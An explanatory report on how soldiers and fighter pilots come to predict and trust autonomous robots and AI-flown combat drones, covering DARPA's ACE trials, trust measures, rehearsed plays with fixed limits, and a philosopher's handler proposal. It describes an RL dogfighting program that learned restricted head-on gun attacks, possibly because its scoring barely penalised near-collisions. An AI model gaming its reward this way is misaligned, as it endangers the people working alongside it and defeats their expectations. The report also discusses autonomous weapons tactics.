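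Signalling a move in advance and explaining it afterwards suit different kinds of surprise. Suppose a robot may leave its route for any of ten rare reasons. If people learn each reason only from an explanation afterwards, they will be surprised ten times before they know them all. A signal such as "leaving route, turning left" warns them in all ten cases, even if they understand none of the reasons, but only if the robot has planned the turn. A robot that slides off the road on mud cannot announce it in advance, and an explanation afterwards may be the only way for people to learn that mud is a problem.

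An explanation also cannot undo the action it explains. If a supply robot turns back while a squad is under fire, the squad loses the ammunition it was counting on, however good the reason. If the same fault is likely to recur, learning the reason in a debrief could still help the next delivery get through.

### From simulators to soldiers

The planning, squad robot and convoy experiments all used simulated vehicles. Simulators let researchers pause the action, repeat the same obstacle and keep the robot's explanations perfectly accurate. Soldiers in the field must also deal with mud, radio failures and noise, and a display is of little use to someone who must watch the ground ahead.

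Some of the Army's research has involved soldiers. In *Soldier-Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues studied visual cues on a display and asked how often soldiers wanted status reports from a robot teammate, and in what format. They also set out to relate these preferences to the soldiers' situation awareness and performance. That is better than just giving soldiers the reports they ask for, because Wright's participants gave low ratings to the display that helped them most.

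The Army also wants crews in armoured vehicles to work with several armed robots at once. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022) describes a concept in which armed robotic vehicles operate alongside combat vehicles that can drive with or without a crew. The robots' sensors should improve soldiers' awareness and might help them decide faster. Soldiers may eventually treat the robots as teammates they depend on instead of tools.

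Results from one student with one screen may not apply to such a crew. If three robots each display a plan, a reason and a forecast, the crew has nine items to follow while also watching outside. One crew member may see that a robot is about to turn while the gunner, who most needs to know, is looking at something else. Army researchers have therefore also tried cues that people can feel or hear, in a laboratory where crews command simulated robotic vehicles.

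A field exercise could test predictability with very little equipment. At intervals, an observer could ask soldiers what each robot will do in the next ten seconds, then compare their answers with what it does. Wrong answers would show which behaviours soldiers fail to anticipate, including those that cause no accident and nobody would think to mention afterwards.

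## Fighter pilots and AI-flown aircraft

A fighter pilot can't stop when a nearby drone does something odd, as a soldier can with a ground robot, and has to fly and fight at the same time. Since 2019, the US military has been studying how pilots might come to trust aircraft flown by software in combat.

Much of this work took place in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. ACE concentrated on dogfights, close-range fights in which the pilots can see each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), written by one of the teams in the programme's opening contest, explains that ACE did so because pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight before moving on to more complicated missions.

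### Head-on gun attacks

Eight companies entered programs in that contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which took place in simulation. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) recounts that the best program beat an expert human pilot in 2020. The program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, won all five fights, largely by attacking head-on with its gun.

Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide. Two jets flying at each other at 200 metres a second each close at 400 metres a second, so when they are 1,000 metres apart they are 2.5 seconds from colliding. In that time a pilot has to aim, fire and turn away.

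The program had learned through reinforcement learning, fighting simulated battles over and over and keeping whatever scored well. If the scoring barely penalizes near collisions, this training does little to teach a program to avoid them. The simulation also supplied the opponent's exact position, information no real jet has.

Head-on attacks might be acceptable for an aircraft with nobody aboard, but they are a problem for a human wingman, who has trained for years under rules that discourage them and would not expect one. Still, anybody who watched all five fights could probably have predicted a head-on attack in a sixth. The behaviour was surprising because it differed from what pilots do, and people can learn to expect such behaviour if they see enough of it.

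### Dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

ACE's developers then loaded their programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it against simulated opponents. In September 2023 it fought a real F-16 flown by a human, according to DailyAI's *DARPA tested an AI-piloted F-16 jet in human vs AI dogfight* (2024). A pilot sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong. Officials told Breaking Defense that the programs "performed well in general" but withheld the win–loss record for national security reasons.

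AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are few. Even if one flight in eight needed a takeover, a run of 21 flights without one would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The result is also better evidence of safety than of predictability, because a safety pilot may let a surprising manoeuvre continue if it isn't dangerous.

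DARPA said in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during those flights, so a pilot who flew both early and late in the series was watching a different opponent by the end.

### What the pilot commands and what the drone decides

The Air Force wants drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It hopes to bring them into service around the end of the decade and to have at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

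Pilots first practised with an older drone as a substitute. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control a General Atomics MQ-20 over Nevada (Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025)). Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, began flight tests that month. In the summer of 2026 both new designs flew beside crewed fighters, but no one in the fighters controlled them.

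That came in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out through its own manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso (2026), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In November several of the drones flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft too distant to see (Stassis (2026), *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December nobody had announced a flight in which one fighter pilot commanded a group of the new drones in a realistic battle.

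Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone* reports that such directives in a test with the MQ-20 included waypoints, a combat air patrol and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. These commands differ greatly in how much they leave the drone to decide. A pilot who sends it to a waypoint knows roughly where it will be in a minute. A pilot who sends it on patrol knows the area it will guard but perhaps not its next turn. Once it is fighting another aircraft, its movements also depend on what the enemy does, so the pilot is least able to predict them when a mistake would be most serious.

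Public accounts of these flights describe what the drones did but do not report whether the F-22 pilots could predict it.

### How ACE measured trust

Some researchers in ACE studied the pilots instead of the aircraft. They worked on a different arrangement, in which the pilot sits in the jet and attends to other tasks while the AI system flies.

The University of Iowa ran flight experiments in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer. According to *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article, the AI system produced control inputs and a safety pilot in the other seat carried them out. Sensors recorded the test pilot's bodily responses and the direction of their head and eyes. A pilot who keeps looking up from other tasks to check the flying presumably trusts the AI system less.

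DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance covered between takeovers. Both measures are ambiguous, because a pilot who never looks up and never takes over may have judged the system correctly or may have stopped paying attention.

SoarTech, a company that measured trust for ACE, tried to separate these cases. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities:

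- P(auto): the chance that the automation succeeds at the task
- P(man): the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand
- P(trust): the pilot's own estimate of P(auto)

Let P(man) and P(auto) be the chances that the pilot and the automation would win a fight, and let P(trust) be the pilot's estimate of P(auto). The pilot trusts the automation too much if P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto), and too little if P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto). Suppose a pilot would win 60 of 100 similar fights and the automation would win 50. If the pilot thinks the automation would win 70, they will let it fly when they should fly themselves. If the automation would actually win 80 but the pilot thinks it would win 50, they will take over when they should let it fly.

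The definition excludes errors that don't change who should fly. A pilot who believes the automation wins 99 fights in 100, when it wins 80, is right to leave it in control, so the pilot is neither overtrusting nor undertrusting it. But that pilot has little reason to watch for the 20 fights it will lose. The definition also concerns whether the automation will succeed, and a pilot can judge that correctly without knowing which way the aircraft is about to turn.

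SoarTech built a virtual reality cockpit with three cues on a simulated helmet display. One showed whether the automation rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another showed its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third, an intent cue, showed the direction and force of a manoeuvre seconds in advance, with a spoken warning if the force would exceed a set level.

Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute reliably. The manoeuvre cue, the one most relevant to predictability, was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where the pilot feels the turn.

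The developers also found that the automation reconsidered its plan several times a second, so they had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Any cue slowed this way will sometimes show a manoeuvre that the automation has already dropped.

The best result comes from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), in which pilots did combat tasks that did not involve flying while the jet went through live manoeuvres, apparently under the control of an AI system. When they had a system designed to help them divide their attention between the tasks and the automation, they performed better, trusted the automation more and had a lower workload than when they did not. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust, none of which directly tests whether a pilot could name the next manoeuvre.

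These results may not carry over to drones. A pilot aboard the aircraft feels every turn and will die if the automation flies into the ground, while a pilot who commands a drone from another aircraft doesn't feel the drone turn and may be looking elsewhere when it does.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) came closer to that situation. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to command four drones against enemy air defences. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each suspected target. Under the rules, a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores misleading. Participants could check each drone's own readings, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

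The researchers concluded that these simple ratings were a useful guide to trust. Their wrist sensors were less useful because the simulator's metal shell caused them to lose much of the data. Wireless wristbands would probably lose at least as much data in a real cockpit.

### Calling a play

A pilot who cannot follow every turn of four drones could instead settle beforehand what each command will make them do. Christopher Miller, who proposed displaced transparency, developed this idea with colleagues and borrowed the term "play" from American football, where it means a named manoeuvre that the whole team has rehearsed. When the quarterback calls the name, every player knows what to do and what the others will do.

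For a drone, the play also needs limits. The example below is invented.

| Part of the play | "Screen north" |
|---|---|
| What the drone always does | Flies about 20 nautical miles north of the fighter and searches for enemy aircraft |
| What the drone may decide | Its route, speed and turns, and where to search first |
| What the drone must not do | Leave the band between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, come within three nautical miles of the fighter, or fire without the pilot's approval |
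| When the play ends | After ten minutes, or when the pilot cancels it |
| What happens if the radio link fails | The drone flies to an agreed point in the south |

The pilot learns from two words what to expect from the drone over the next ten minutes, including what it will do if they can no longer talk to it. The forecast deliberately leaves out the drone's next turn, but the pilot knows that no turn will bring it within three nautical miles.

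Miller, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested plays in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against the same number of opponents. Depending on the condition, they could call plays, steer robots one by one, or do both. When the opponents' approach changed unpredictably, people who could do both won more often and more quickly than those limited to one method. Plays therefore worked best as an addition to direct control, which people needed when no play suited the situation. The researchers scored the game's outcome, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that players knew what their robots would do.

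Mercado and colleagues' base defence experiment also used plays, but it had no condition without them.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes another experiment, which tested the effect of a fixed limit on where an automated pilot could fly. People who were not pilots worked with the automated pilot in a simulated search of the sea. In one version, it flew from waypoint to waypoint, and the person had to step in to keep it away from enemy ships that could damage the aircraft. In the other, it used the mathematical limit to keep clear of the ships by itself.

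With the limit, the aircraft suffered less damage and the team's performance was more predictable, but missions took longer. People were also less aware of what was going on. Only 44.4 per cent correctly answered a question about the situation, compared with 70.3 per cent of those who had to handle avoidance themselves. People who can rely on a limit have one less reason to look. That is harmless while the limit holds, but it leaves them poorly prepared if a sensor fails to detect a ship.

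The Air Force calls the F-22 pilot a "quarterback", but it has not said publicly whether its drones will use rehearsed plays of this kind.

### Officials on data and simulation

Senior figures in the Air Force have said in 2026 what they think pilots need. Their statements are opinions from experience and not measurements.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference in December that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the drones and their sensors are connected. Trevithick reports that Cropsey wanted decisions in battle to be largely intuitive, and compared a good interface to a phone, which is complex inside and simple to use. Officials and companies have suggested three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. If each drone sent one message a minute, a pilot with eight drones would receive one every 7.5 seconds on average.

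Cropsey's worry fits Vogl and colleagues' workload results better than it fits the vehicle planning experiments, where extra information helped. His phone comparison also leaves out the difficult part, which is that the drone acts between commands, while a phone does nothing until somebody touches it.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that operators will have to build trust over time through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Cropsey likewise wants pilots to make their mistakes "in the virtual space" before anyone risks their life.

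In a simulator, pilots can cheaply see hundreds of engagements, including ones in which the drone fails. They learn the right expectations only if the simulated drone runs the same software as the real one and receives equally imperfect sensor data. Kendall also spoke of trust, but a pilot can come out of a simulator trusting a drone more without getting any better at predicting what it will do.

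### Wood's case against explanations in combat

The philosopher Nathan Wood goes further than the officials, arguing in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a weapon much more than the people who use it in battle.

He starts with weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar. Their users need to know when the weapons will work and when they won't, and can know this without being able to say why.

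When nobody supervises a system during its mission, there is no one to read an explanation. Engineers could produce explanations beforehand, but they would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the machine might meet. That list would be too long to use unless somebody shortened it, which would leave out cases that matter.

That leaves systems with a human supervisor, where explanations look most useful. Wood thinks that short explanations will omit the subtle factors behind a decision and that full ones will take too long to read. Explanations can also mislead, and he cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software marked the parts of a photograph that supported its answer. The marks for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" were almost the same.

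Finally, Wood argues that if a system explains itself, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can operate it, and may treat the explanation as a formality. They would then spend less effort on the close teamwork that he considers the real safeguard.

The experiments under time pressure partly support this argument, but it is too sweeping. Being given reasons helped the students in Mercado's study spot wrong plans, and fighter pilots planning a mission may also know things the software doesn't. Wood accepts that explanations could add to good teamwork, and he does not claim to have measured how often they harm it.

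He also underestimates the risk in dogfights. He writes that opaque programs are less troubling there because targeting mistakes and unwanted new behaviours are unlikely. But the best-known result of the AlphaDogfight Trials was a tactic that training rules restrict, and Patriot missiles shot down two friendly combat jets in 2003. The opponent in a dogfight is usually visible, which makes targeting mistakes less likely, but a drone that fights beyond visual range doesn't have that advantage.

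### Knowing a machine as a handler knows a dog

Wood wants familiarity instead of explanations. Military dogs are also opaque, but soldiers can work with them because a handler learns when the dog is reliable and when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his Labrador, Buddy, including one that means food is nearby and the lead should go on at once. He doubts he could teach a stranger to do this from a description, because "faster and more frantic" means nothing to someone who has never seen the dog sniff normally.

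Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, turns the comparison into a proposal. People who work with opaque AI systems should be their handlers instead of their users:

- They take part while the system is being trained, see the data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it.
- They decide during a mission whether conditions are suitable for letting it act, and bear responsibility for the outcome.
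- They help technicians find faults afterwards, and have a say in how the system is retrained.

Trying to break the system is probably the most useful part, because a handler who looks for failures would find them sooner than one who waits for them, and would find them outside battle.

Wood's argument is weakest where it moves from familiarity to prediction. He notes that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well, despite being familiar with them, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler's "gut feeling" might be knowledge or only confidence, and the handler can't tell which by how it feels. Confidence was a poor guide in Schuff and colleagues' study. Wood leaves the effect of explanations on handlers to future experiments, and his own proposal also needs to be tested experimentally.

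He also concedes that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. This matters more for drones than for dogs, because people share a long history and many of the same fears with dogs. A handler can guess that gunfire will upset a dog that has never heard it, but a pilot has no similar basis for guessing what jamming or deliberately corrupted training data will do to a neural network.

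Software updates are a more serious objection because, unlike a dog's brain, the software that flies an aircraft can be replaced. In February 2026 the YFQ-44A flew with software from Shield AI, then switched in the air to Anduril's own (Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*). According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys open autonomy system*, the Air Force wants this flexibility so that it can quickly put the best program on any compatible aircraft. A pilot could therefore know the aircraft well but be unfamiliar with the software flying it.

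Wood suggests pairing the handler with a program rather than an airframe. He wants to keep soldiers from risking their lives for a replaceable machine, but the pairing would also help pilots predict what an AI-flown aircraft will do, since what they learned about the program would still apply when it moved to another airframe. It would not help when developers change the program, because the pilot's expectations may then be wrong.

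The number of pilots is also a problem. At three to eight drones per fighter, 500 drones would need roughly 60 to 170 pilots in the air at once, and the Air Force would have to train more than that. They could not all attend the training of one program the way a handler raises one dog. But unlike dogs, drones with identical software share their habits, so a quirk that one pilot discovers on Monday can be in every squadron's briefing on Tuesday. Identical software also means that one fault can appear in every drone at once, a danger that Wood himself points out.

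### Predictable to a wingman but not to an enemy

Letting everyone predict the machine does no harm in an airliner or a hospital corridor, but it is dangerous in combat, because an enemy who can predict what an aircraft will do can more easily shoot it down.

Suppose a drone under attack can break left, break right, climb or dive. If it always breaks left, an enemy who has noticed will aim there every time. If it chooses at random, the enemy will guess right only one time in four, but the friendly pilot can no longer predict its teammate's move any better than the enemy can.

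But the enemy needs the drone's exact path to hit it, while the friendly pilot mostly needs to know that the drone won't collide with them, shoot at them or abandon its task. If all four escapes stay at least three nautical miles from the fighter, the pilot can let the drone pick one at random. The invented play above works this way, fixing the limits and letting tactics vary within them.

In combat, an exaggerated movement like those of Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arms would show the enemy as well as the pilot what the aircraft is about to do. A symbol sent over an encrypted link to the pilot's display avoids this, but if the enemy jams the link, the pilot has to fall back on the agreed play.

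Fixed limits still help an enemy predict the drone's moves. If the enemy learns that the drone never dives, only three escapes remain, and a guess will be right one time in three. An enemy might also fly close to the crewed fighter, knowing that the drone is not allowed to follow. An enemy can learn such limits from exercises or from wreckage, since the military intends to risk drones where it would not risk pilots.

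Changing the limits often would help keep them secret, but it would also make the aircraft less familiar to pilots, as a software update does. A reasonable compromise would be to change only some of the rules. Those that protect friendly aircraft, such as minimum distances and permission to fire, would stay the same for years, even at the risk that the enemy learns them. Rules about how to attack or escape could change from one mission to the next, because a wingman depends on them less.

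The head-on gun attack shows how this might work. The training rule against it protects both pilots in an exercise, where the opponent is a colleague. In war, a drone could keep its distance from friendly aircraft and be free to attack an enemy head-on. The pilot would need to know only that the drone will never attack a friend this way, and would not have to predict its attacks on enemies. How far the pilot could rely on this would depend on how well the drone can tell friend from enemy.
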